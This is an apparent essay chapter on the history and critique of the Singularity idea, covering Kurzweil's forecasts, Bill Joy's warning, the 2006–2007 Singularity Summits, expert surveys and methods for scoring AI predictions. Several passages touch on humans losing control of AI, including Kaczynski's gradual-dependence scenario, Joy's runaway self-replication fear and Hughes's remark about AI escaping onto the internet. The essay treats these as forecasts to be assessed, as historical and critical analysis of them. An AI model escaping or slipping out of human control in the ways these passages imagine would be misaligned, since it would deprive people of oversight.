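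Kurzweil made several forecasts that people can check. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or roughly 10¹⁶ each.

| Forecast in the 2005 book | Due by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers with the raw power of a brain | 2010 | Japan's K computer reached it in 2011 |
| The same power in a personal computer | 2020 | Good PCs of 2020 were roughly 100 to 1,000 times too slow |
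| A detailed understanding of every region of the brain | About 2025 | Neuroscientists are still far from it |
| A computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | One model passed a five-minute version in 2025 |

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) gave the background to his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who did not believe that a machine would pass by 2029. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time after five minutes, when the researchers had told it to play a humanlike character. The length of the test matters a good deal, though. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook an older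 model for a person. The bet gives each judge two hours with each candidate. Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), asked whether a machine would pass under the bet's rules in time, and forecasters have put the chance at 85 per cent.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 therefore looks good, though his reasoning for it looks weaker. He was right that much more computing power would help, but he thought engineers would get the software by scanning the brain and copying how it works. The models that now pass short Turing tests instead learned mainly from enormous quantities of text.

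The case for 2045 is weaker. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs Kurzweil's argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines match the computing power of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's new machines are a billion times as powerful as all those brains together. Kurzweil called this the Singularity. AI Impacts could see no reason why the great disruption should come only at a billion times humanity's total, when machines would match that total more than a decade earlier. The argument also requires computing power per dollar to double 30 times in about 14 years, or once every five or six months. In 2005 Kurzweil reported one doubling a year,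 and by 2020 PCs had fallen behind his schedule.

Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed how much he expects intelligence to grow by then. In WNYC Studios' public radio interview *The Future Brain*, he said that by 2045 people would have multiplied the intelligence of their civilisation "a billionfold". MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reported that in an October 2025 lecture he put the gain by 2045 at "a millionfold". The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. But if he calculated the date from the size of the gain, a gain a thousand times smaller should have moved the date about five years earlier.

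The economist John Quiggin reviewed the book in 2005 and republished the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with the joke that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always 20 years away. The joke is unfair to Kurzweil, who has kept 2029 as his date for AI passing the Turing test since at least 2002.

Of the three claims in the popular story, Kurzweil firmly believed that self-improvement would run away. He rejected the claim that the future beyond the Singularity was unknowable. In 2005 he wrote that he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past the event horizon, and he described life beyond it in detail, including microscopic robots in the bloodstream. He was inconsistent about control. In the 2001 essay he warned that progress would "literally get out of our control", but in both works he also promised that superhuman machines would serve the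 people who chose to remain unenhanced. He was optimistic because he expected people to merge with the machines, so that the minds in charge would still be human in some sense. Journalists often preferred the darker version. Fortune wrote that "strictly biological" humans would be unable to comprehend the Singularity, and BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* quotes Kurzweil describing 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

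### Joy's warning and the Singularity Institute

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar during a technology conference, and Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy (2000) described his alarm in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in Wired magazine. He had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but now he was hearing "from someone I respected" that they might come soon.

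Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil's book quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski wrote that if machines make all their own decisions, nobody can guess the results, "because it is impossible to guess how such machines might behave". But he also predicted that people would let machines decide more and more because the machines decided better, until society was too complicated for humans to run and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". This version of the uncontrollability claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion, a hostile machine or a sudden break. Like Good's story about the power switch, it also predicts how people would lose control.

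Joy mainly feared self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine might copy itself and get out of control. He expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as they were in 2000. He discussed his fears with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

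In July 2000 the director of an American supercomputing partnership published a reply to Joy's essay that mentioned the "buzz" around it and an interview with Joy on CNN (Karin, 2000). Debate organisers often paired Joy, as the pessimist, with Kurzweil, as the optimist. Kurzweil noticed that he usually ended up defending Joy, because other panellists doubted that the technologies would work at all. Audiences therefore heard two famous engineers agree that the technologies would arrive, though they disagreed about whether the future would be good.

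That same month, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its successor, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". By 2007 the institute described its work as research on safe AI and public education about it. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until somebody has worked out how to align AI with human interests. Through all these changes of policy, the institute has kept its founders' belief that superhuman AI would matter enormously.

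### The summits of 2006 and 2007

The institute and Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006, with Kurzweil as the main speaker. The event listing *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006) advertised free admission and about 1,800 seats. *Is the singularity near?*, a blog post by an attendee, quotes the printed programme's description of the Singularity as a hypothetical "event horizon" beyond which "our models of the future cease to give reliable answers". The notice that Slashdot ran in September 2007 defined it more bluntly as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "beyond which the future becomes unpredictable".

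These definitions include a conclusion that needs an argument. If a speaker persuades an audience that engineers will build superhuman AI by 2045, that alone doesn't show whether people can foresee the results. But if "the Singularity" means superhuman AI beyond which nobody can predict anything, the audience also comes to believe in unpredictability, although the speaker has given no reason for it. Vinge had at least offered the comparison with animals, and in 1998 he had retreated to a milder claim. The programme's wording is milder than Slashdot's, because better models might succeed where today's fail. Neither definition matches the view of the main speaker in 2006, who thought that people could say quite a lot about life after the Singularity.

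The institute hired the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco for the second summit, on 8 and 9 September 2007. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) announced 17 speakers. They included the roboticist Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Google's director of research Peter Norvig, an engineer from IBM, several founders of AI companies, a technology forecaster and a vice-president of the Templeton Foundation, which funds work on science and religion. The announcement identified only Brooks as an AI researcher at a university. Kurzweil joined by video.

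The speakers held a range of views. Brooks argued that the Singularity would be a period, not an event, Norvig questioned whether progress was accelerating, and Stephen Omohundro, who ran a small AI company, spoke about how self-improving AI would behave. Others were extremely confident and gave timelines that have long since passed. Bailey (2007) reports in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive AI, expected true AI "almost certainly in less than 10 years". Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research, called his talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity", though he thought this would happen only if people really tried.

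The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, hosted the event. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists him as a founder of the series with Kurzweil and the institute, but neither it nor Emerson's announcement identifies who paid for the 2007 meeting. Tickets cost $50 and included two lunches and an evening reception. Even 1,000 buyers would have brought in only $50,000. Emerson wrote that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars per person, so donors probably covered part of the bill.

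Bailey, who covered the summit for Reason magazine, counted "600 or so" attendees, while Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, put attendance at about 1,000, with more than 40 media outlets present. Omohundro was an adviser to the institute, so Bailey had less reason to round up. Either way, the audience was small, and the summit reached the public mainly through reporters. Bailey opened his article by asking whether a super-smart AI would keep humans as pets or turn the whole Earth into computer hardware.

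### Why the idea caught on

The best-documented reason the belief became popular is that people worked hard to spread it. Emerson said he created the summit because only a small group of scientists knew about the issue, and kept the price low to draw a crowd. The press release for the first summit, which Yudkowsky forwarded to a mailing list (*Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006), listed a separate contact for the business press and bloggers. Kurzweil's publicist blogged from the event.

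The argument is also very short, which makes it easy to repeat but lets readers spot its gaps quickly. The Slashdot notice stated Good's reasoning in three sentences and received 543 comments. In one of the first, an anonymous reader asked what would happen if each increase in a designer's intelligence produced a smaller increase in the intelligence of its best design. Another reader answered, "This is the Nerd Rapture, and heresy will not be tolerated!" If the increases did shrink, the series would level off, as it does in the example where each machine adds half as much as the one before.

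Joy's essay shows how persuasive a famous advocate can be. Joy had heard talk of intelligent robots before and ignored it, but he changed his mind partly because of Kurzweil's "proven ability to imagine and create the future". This is only one man's account, but Joy then persuaded others in the same way, as a celebrated engineer whom people could not easily dismiss as an enemy of technology.

The evidence about films is more mixed. Slashdot's readers joked about killer robots sent back in time and minds floating through space in a giant grey cube, and several speakers at the summit used robots from film and television as illustrations. Such stories give people a picture of what superhuman AI might look like, but they can also make the idea easier to dismiss. Joy knew the Borg, the half-robotic villains of *Star Trek*, and asked himself why they had never worried him.

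Kurzweil's charts and parables probably also helped spread the idea, though nobody seems to have tested this. In his favourite story, the inventor of chess asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through, the emperor owes a large field's worth. By the end he owes 18 million trillion grains, which would take rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. The story is memorable and shows how doubling surprises people, but it also shows doubling reaching a limit, since no emperor could have supplied that much rice. Some readers found the graphs off-putting. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its writer dismissed the whole idea after seeing a Wikipedia article full of exponential curves.

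The sociologist James Hughes told the 2007 summit that the movement resembled millennialism, the religious expectation that the present world will soon end and a perfect one will replace it. Hughes himself believed that machines with greater-than-human minds were likely within 50 years. In the transcript, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he says that he has probably believed in such AI since he was twelve, and that many in the audience believe "for not entirely rational reasons". He complained that people would admit the danger of catastrophe and then call for full speed ahead, trusting a few programmers to make the AI friendly. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI*, an article of 2008 and a book of 2010. He found that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec shared several themes with ancient Jewish and Christian writings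 about the end of the world, including a transformed universe and new, perfected bodies for the faithful.

The likeness to millennialism is easy to document. Kurzweil called the last stage of history "The Universe Wakes Up" and promised that people would live as long as they wanted. But this resemblance does not show why people believe in the Singularity. Researchers would need evidence about the believers, for example that people with strong hopes of immortality find the argument more convincing than others who know just as much about computers. Hughes himself did not think that fear of a catastrophe was always millennialist. He said it was sensible to worry about nuclear war and work for arms control, but not to walk around certain that the war would happen.

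The philosopher Daniel Dennett later wrote in Edge's *The Singularity* that the idea has the marks of an urban legend: it sounds scientifically possible, it ends with a delicious shudder ("We'd be ruled by robots!"), and it has illustrious converts. This fits the newspaper coverage well, but Dennett gives no evidence about how the idea spread. He was more worried that people would hand decisions to machines that understand almost nothing, because each step makes sense at the time. Joy had feared a similar drift into dependence.

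None of these explanations shows that the idea is false. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by a fire, when he saw a snake seize its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because experiments support it. Superhuman AI could likewise arrive in 2045 even if everyone who expects it is hoping for heaven. The explanations do weaken one argument for the idea, which is that so many people believe it. If a claim would have spread whether or not it was true, because it is short, thrilling and well advertised, its popularity is weak evidence that it is true.

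### How many people believed it

Most people surveyed in these years had a special interest in the subject. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) knew of two earlier studies when they wrote *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*. In the first, selected academics at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research estimated when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent "never". In the second, the entrepreneur Bruce Klein asked a similar question online in 2007. Most of the 888 respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence within half a century.

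Goertzel and colleagues questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on human-level AI. Most were optimistic that it would come fairly soon, and four saw a better than 60 per cent chance that the first machine to pass the Turing test would turn out badly for humanity, whoever built it. Goertzel and colleagues concluded that the belief that human-level AI was "just around the corner" was no longer fringe. But the participants had chosen to attend a conference on building it, and Goertzel himself had spoken of a Singularity within nine years. The academics of 2006 were much more representative of the field, and most of them did not expect human-level AI in their lifetimes, a view that now looks too cautious.

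In February 2009 a panel on the long-term future of AI met at Asilomar in California. It was set up by Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. That August Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, reported that the members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control, but recommended more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. The panel was a discussion among invited experts rather than a vote, but it suggests that most leading researchers had heard the popular story and did not accept it.

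None of these surveys sampled the general public, so they do not show how many people believed in the Singularity in 2007, or had even heard of it. It was a popular belief in the sense that newspapers and websites repeated it to large audiences, who may or may not have been convinced.

In regular polls, many people now say they worry about AI, but they can do so without believing in a Singularity. Someone can fear that an army will give AI control of its missiles without expecting machines to redesign themselves or the future to become impossible to picture. Yudkowsky said at the 2007 summit that there were already three definitions of the Singularity, so a pollster would have to choose one before counting believers.

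## The objection that the predictions are too vague, 2007

Peter Thiel opened the 2007 summit by predicting that the twenty-first century would be far greater "and/or far more terrible" than the twentieth, according to Orban (2007), in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007*. This prediction rules out very little besides a century much like the last one. It would be correct whether people cured every disease or an engineered plague killed most of them.

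Critics found the same fault in the Singularity itself. Vinge had claimed that the future beyond superhuman AI was unknowable. If so, nobody has any reason to expect either paradise or ruin. As Bostrom had pointed out in 1998, the claim also gives no guidance about which actions would help. Events could not prove the claim wrong either, because whatever happened after superhuman AI, a believer could reply that nobody had really foreseen it and dismiss any correct forecast as luck.

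Vinge drew part of this conclusion himself in a February 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007). He compared people trying to imagine events after the Singularity to a flatworm trying to imagine opera, and accepted that this made long-term thinking impractical in such a future. He spent the rest of the talk on futures without a Singularity.

Speakers at the summit were less careful. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) reported that several of them compared superhuman AI to a black hole that nobody can see into. According to Bailey, however, Peter Voss looked forward to AI equal to 100,000 scientists with PhDs, working day and night on ageing. If nobody can know what superhuman AI will be like, nobody can predict this either. Corwin also thought that the comparison made AI sound more definite than it was. Black holes had begun as part of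 a theory of the universe, she wrote, but there was no "AI-shaped hole in human reality".

The vagueness objection applies to the claim that superhuman AI is unknowable. Kurzweil gave dates, which can turn out to be wrong, and Good described a mechanism, which may or may not work, so critics need other arguments against their claims.

### The price of a safe forecast

A hypothetical example shows what a forecaster gains and loses by being vague. Suppose exactly one of ten outcomes will happen, and two forecasters each assign a probability to every outcome. A common way to score each forecaster, in bits, is to take the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and each halving of the probability lowers the score by one bit.

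The cautious forecaster gives each of the ten outcomes 10 per cent, and so scores log₂(0.1) = −3.3 whatever happens. The bold forecaster gives a favourite 60 per cent and splits the other 40 per cent evenly among the remaining nine, at about 4.4 per cent each. The bold forecaster then scores −0.7 if the favourite wins and −4.5 if it loses. The cautious forecaster therefore scores 1.2 bits higher than the bold one when the favourite loses, and 2.6 bits lower when it wins.

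Over many such forecasts, the bold forecaster scores better on average than the cautious one if the favourites win more than about 31 per cent of the time. If they win 60 per cent of the time, as the forecast implies, the bold forecaster's average score is −2.2. If they win only 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance, the average is −4.1 and the cautious forecaster does better. Spreading the probabilities evenly is therefore the right policy for somebody who knows nothing. However, the cautious forecaster gets the same score every time, and so never learns anything from it.

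An even spread of probability also commits the forecaster to a specific level of risk. If one of the ten outcomes is human extinction, the cautious forecaster has put the risk at one in ten, which is higher than most people would accept on a flight. But the figure depends on how the outcomes are listed. It would be 50 per cent if the list had only survival and extinction, and 1 per cent if it had extinction and 99 ways to survive. A forecaster who doesn't know what will happen has no basis for choosing between these lists. Nobody can score Thiel's forecast, because he gave no probabilities.

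### Three theories under one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who spoke after Brooks on the first morning, thought people were mixing up different theories. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, published that September, Yudkowsky (2007) separated them and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much to expect | Technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
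| Event horizon | Minds cleverer than human ones will make the future different in kind, and weirder than most science fiction | Only a mind at least as clever can tell what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one other of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level before it meets physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky |

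The core claims support one another. If technology is speeding up, for instance, smarter-than-human minds may arrive sooner. But the strong claims conflict, as they do when someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict the computers of 2099. On the strong event-horizon view, the attempt is hopeless because it requires outguessing superhuman minds. But the strong intelligence-explosion view implies that the prediction greatly underestimates progress, because minds running at the speed of transistors would improve technology faster than human engineers ever did.

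Yudkowsky did not spell out the conflict between the event horizon and the explosion. The explosion is a predicted rapid surge to superintelligence after AI passes human intelligence. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, as the event horizon view holds, nobody can predict a surge.

Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools of thought about the Singularity into "Singularity paste". He thought a "dreaded fourth meaning" was worse, in which crazy nerds expect some unspecified huge thing to happen. He blamed this meaning on people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article. He could also have blamed the organisers, whose 2006 programme had defined the Singularity by what people would not know about it. He also rejected definitions that came without an argument. An old Extropian FAQ had defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before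 it begins to slow. Yudkowsky asked what made that moment interesting, apart from the definition.

Separating the schools answers much of the objection, because two of the three strong claims could turn out to be false. A few decades without progress in computing would refute the strong claim about accelerating change, and a superhuman AI that could find no way to improve itself would count heavily against an intelligence explosion. It is much harder to imagine what would refute absolute unpredictability. None of the schools includes the claim that superhuman AI cannot be controlled, even though that claim frightened Joy and newspapers covered it widely.

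Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had spoken at the first summit and found the scenario "murky". His complaint was close to Yudkowsky's. He thought Kurzweil and Moravec blended sensible ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that readers could hardly separate them. The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* describes how he later changed his mind about what machines could do. In a 2023 interview, he said the human mind was less mysterious and complex than he had imagined. That undermines his old doubts about AI, but it does not make the 2007 forecasts any clearer.

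### The wrong questions

Rodney Brooks expected AI with general abilities to arrive, and pointed out to the audience that he had said "when", not "if". He objected to how people pictured it. *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007) quotes him as saying that Hollywood takes the world exactly as it is and adds one thing. He argued that everything else would also have changed by the time such AI appeared.

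The crowd that watched the first hot-air balloon over Paris in 1783 had no grounds for thinking about aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks thought people in 2007 were just as badly placed to ask the right questions about AI. He called the Singularity "a period, not an event". He thought people might by then have robots at home and brain implants descended from the hearing implants of 2007, so there might be no clear line between humans and machines, and nobody might notice the turning point. He also thought AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as somebody was to accidentally build a Boeing 747 in the back yard.

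This is a different complaint from vagueness, since a forecast can be definite and still answer the wrong question. But people in 1783 were not as helpless as Brooks implied. In January 1784 Benjamin Franklin, who had watched the flights in Paris, imagined five thousand balloons landing ten thousand soldiers behind a country's defences. Airborne troops did arrive about 150 years later, in aeroplanes and gliders, so Franklin had identified a real danger even though he had the wrong machine and gave no date.

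Brooks made definite forecasts of his own. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit* gives his formula for the iPod, Apple's pocket music player, in which $400 buys 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003, with the amount doubling every year. He predicted that by 2020 the player would hold every film ever made. The formula gives 1.3 million gigabytes for 2020, but the iPod that Apple sold for $399 that year held 256, about 5,000 times less. His forecast kept the world of 2007 and changed only the size of the disk, but by 2020 people were watching films on their phones over the internet and had little use for so much storage.

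He also pointed out that a robot cart covered 20 metres in six hours in the late 1970s and a robot car covered about 200 kilometres in roughly the same time in 2005, so the distance had doubled every two years. At that rate, a robot car 20 years later would travel five times round the Earth in six hours.

According to Lamis, Brooks also quoted a saying, which he credited to the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, that people overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. In Econlib's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he credited it to the forecaster Roy Amara instead. The saying is a good warning against impatience, but it is as hard to refute as anything Thiel said, because it does not specify when the short term ends.

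Peter Norvig asked whether progress was accelerating at all. The blog post *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007) describes his talk as an analysis of how to evaluate technical change. One of his examples was a forecast that greatly underestimated progress. In a 1986 novel set 1,500 years in the future, Clarke imagined a library of a few billion pages that one user at a time could search in tens of seconds. Twenty years later, Google was storing tens of billions of pages and answering tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second.

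Norvig did not think everything followed this pattern. He said world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, with no sign of acceleration, and that average life expectancy had done much the same. The 1.6 per cent figure fits output per person, since total output grew nearly twice as fast. Growth at that rate is exponential and multiplies output by almost five in a century, but Kurzweil's theory required the rate itself to rise.

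Bailey reported two answers from Kurzweil. The first was that his projections of accelerating progress were generally about information technology. This was a considerable retreat from 2001, when he wrote that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He also argued that output figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, while a vastly better iMac cost $1,149 in 2007. Kurzweil was right that such gains are hard to measure, but American statisticians had been adjusting their figures for better computers since the 1980s.

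In *Singular Simplicity*, the German philosopher Nordmann (2008) denied that technology was speeding up, comparing his grandmother's lifetime with his own. Between the 1880s and the 1960s she had seen the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, plastics and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrial countries had fallen by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. One reader agreed at first, but then listed well over a hundred changes since about 1957, from pacemakers to container shipping. Another pointed out that the result depends on which inventions one selects. Kurzweil's chart of milestones has the same weakness.

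Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are still of this kind, and that they are more philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change than disagreements about the technology. This seems right about Nordmann's grandmother example, since no measurement will establish whether antibiotics matter more than the internet. It is less true of Norvig's figures, which would have changed if growth had changed, though a century of steady growth does not rule out a sudden jump. Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, read economic history as a series of abrupt jumps that came with little warning.

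### From "if" to "then"

In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, the rhetoric lecturer Dale Carrico (2007) said he thought the promises were incoherent, and he was not asking for sharper forecasts. In his view, superintelligence, very long life and material abundance were God's perfect knowledge, unlimited power and perfect goodness in technological disguise. Theologians had never managed to combine these attributes. For instance, a being that can do anything seems unable to know in advance everything that will happen.

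But a machine can be a better engineer than any human without knowing everything. Carrico accepted that no technology could deliver the literal attributes of God. He argued that the words get their excitement from religion and whatever sense they have from ordinary science and medicine. In a short summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he complained that such talk was "hyperbolically unrealistic" and damaged urgently needed public debates.

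Nick Tarleton, a reader of Carrico's blog, replied in the comments on *Still More on Superlativity* (2007) that a technology isn't unlikely just because some people treat it religiously. He added that whether a small group could build a powerful AI is largely a technical question. Carrico responded that monks debating how many angels fit on a pinhead can also be clever and rigorous. He cared more about the present effects of such talk, which he thought fed hype and fear and encouraged contempt for democratic decisions. He may have been right about those effects, but he did not address whether a small group could build a powerful AI.

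Another exchange on the blog shows how much a specific claim can help. Under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a reader using the name Utilitarian was arguing with a critic about whether the movement was a cult, and asked what the critic's phrase "extremely, extremely dubious" meant as a number. The critic said that a number would only give a false sense of precision, but then put the probability of one particular claim, that a lone amateur might accidentally create a dangerous AI over the Christmas holidays, at "a fat zero", and Utilitarian agreed.

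In April 2007, *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) described how a vague possibility can turn into an urgent demand. A writer begins with something that might happen, such as a cure for ageing. *If* people could cure ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder. But the writer then drops the "if" and concludes that anyone who questions the research now is an accomplice to murder. Nordmann thought this wasted ethical concern, which he called a scarce resource. He contrasted this reasoning with the response to global warming, where people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it.

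One of Nordmann's examples can now be checked. In 2002 paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits a minute using only brain signals, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that the existing method took enormous concentration, and that nobody knew how particular thoughts corresponded to events in the brain. He was right to distrust the extrapolation, as the date was too early. But in 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, the faster being about half the speed of conversation. The implants picked up the brain's attempts to move the muscles of speech, so the engineers did not have to work out how to read thoughts, which Nordmann had wrongly assumed was necessary.

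Nordmann also attacked Bostrom, who had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on "a big assumption", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating two possibilities as equally likely because neither was certain. That would be a mistake, because the probabilities would depend on how the outcomes were listed, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer one list over another. But a possibility can be worth considering even when it is much less likely than not, and Bostrom had concluded only that people should consider this one. As of December 2026, a scenario for 2050 without human-level AI is the one that needs defending.

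Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, took a position between Nordmann and the people Nordmann criticised. He thought speculation has a place in thinking about new technologies, as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and do not present it as applied ethics.

### Preparing without a forecast

Uncertainty about what superhuman AI would do is a poor reason to relax, because it is not evidence of safety. Households insure against fires that will probably never happen, because a fire would cost them so much. By the same reasoning, even a small chance of disaster from superhuman AI might justify a good deal of work to prevent it.

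But insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and that buying insurance does not cause fires. Preparing for superhuman AI likewise requires at least a rough idea of the odds and of which precautions help, and anyone who thinks the future is absolutely unknowable can have neither. Believing that such AI would matter enormously is not enough to choose a policy, since the Singularity Institute and its successor have based opposite policies on that belief.

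This reply works best for precautions that make sense in many futures. Hughes argued at the summit for practical steps to protect people from machine minds. He described the Storm worm, a malicious program that he said had infected more than 50 million computers and attacked people who tried to stop it. Defences against such programs would be useful even if no AI escaped onto the internet.

One of Carrico's readers asked in what year it would first have been useful to discuss nuclear weapons in public. The answer may be as early as 1914, when H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a novel, though his bombs went on exploding for days and he did not know how anyone could build one. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. When he thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later, he knew from Wells what it might lead to, so he kept his patent secret. This case is unusual, because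 most fictional superweapons have never become real.

Some advocates also named signs to watch for. In his February talk, Vinge described the signs that no Singularity was coming. He thought the most plausible reason would be that programmers never learned to use the hardware's growing power. Big software projects would fail so badly that money could not disguise it. Customers would lose interest in faster machines that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would slow down even though physics still allowed progress. He called the early part of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

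These are good predictions because people can check whether they came true. As of December 2026, the opposite has happened. Programmers hand much of their work to AI, and AI developers want all the fast chips they can get. This removes the reason for doubt that Vinge took most seriously. It does not show that the Singularity is coming, since AI could keep improving for decades without getting out of control or becoming impossible to understand.

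### Marking the forecasters

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, set out a method for judging predictions about AI, many of which had reached their target dates by then. Under their method, people who believe a prediction must expect to see something different from people who do not. They distinguished dated forecasts, scenarios of the form "if this happens, that will follow", plans for building something, and general statements about AI or the study of it. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 is a dated forecast, Good's intelligence explosion is a scenario, and the unknowability claim is a general statement about forecasting.

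Armstrong and colleagues first extract a claim that could turn out to be false, which sometimes shows how little a grand statement rules out. For example, one researcher had shown that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance, but this still allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet. They then look for hidden assumptions. To test a supposed law of history, they suggest imagining that events had gone slightly differently. A few more meteors could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a second, worse Black Death could have prevented the Renaissance, so they reject Kurzweil's general law of acceleration. Moore's law does much better on this test, because it is hard to think of a small change that would have stopped it while technological civilisation carried on.

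Forecasts that gave a date for AI were specific enough to be wrong, but they did badly, and their precision did not come from knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues used 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012. When dates after 2100 are left out, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, so the experts agreed with one another hardly more than the non-experts did. Over a third of all the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing.

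Kurzweil's record was better. Armstrong and colleagues divided the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged them, allowing him until 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and 11 per cent were "cannot decide", so vagueness was a fairly small part of Kurzweil's problem. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent impressive for predictions that were often quite specific. But even specific predictions can score very differently depending on who judges them. Armstrong and colleagues were less impressed by the reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned, one of which gave him 102 out of 108 and another 127 out of 147.

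Armstrong and colleagues also separated achievements that need only hard work from those that need new ideas, which are much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. If building AI was as hard as proving the hypothesis, they wrote, forecasts of its arrival deserved much less trust.

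The same method can make the unknowability claim testable. Absolute unpredictability does not constrain anyone's expectations, but a weaker claim does: once superhuman AI exists, nobody will forecast its effects better than a person who assigns every outcome the same probability. In the example with ten outcomes, nobody would average better than −3.3 bits, and a forecaster who regularly did would refute the claim. Stephen Omohundro, speaking at the same summit, thought he could already name several things that almost any self-improving AI would do.

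## The argument that self-improving AI would be predictable, 2007 and after

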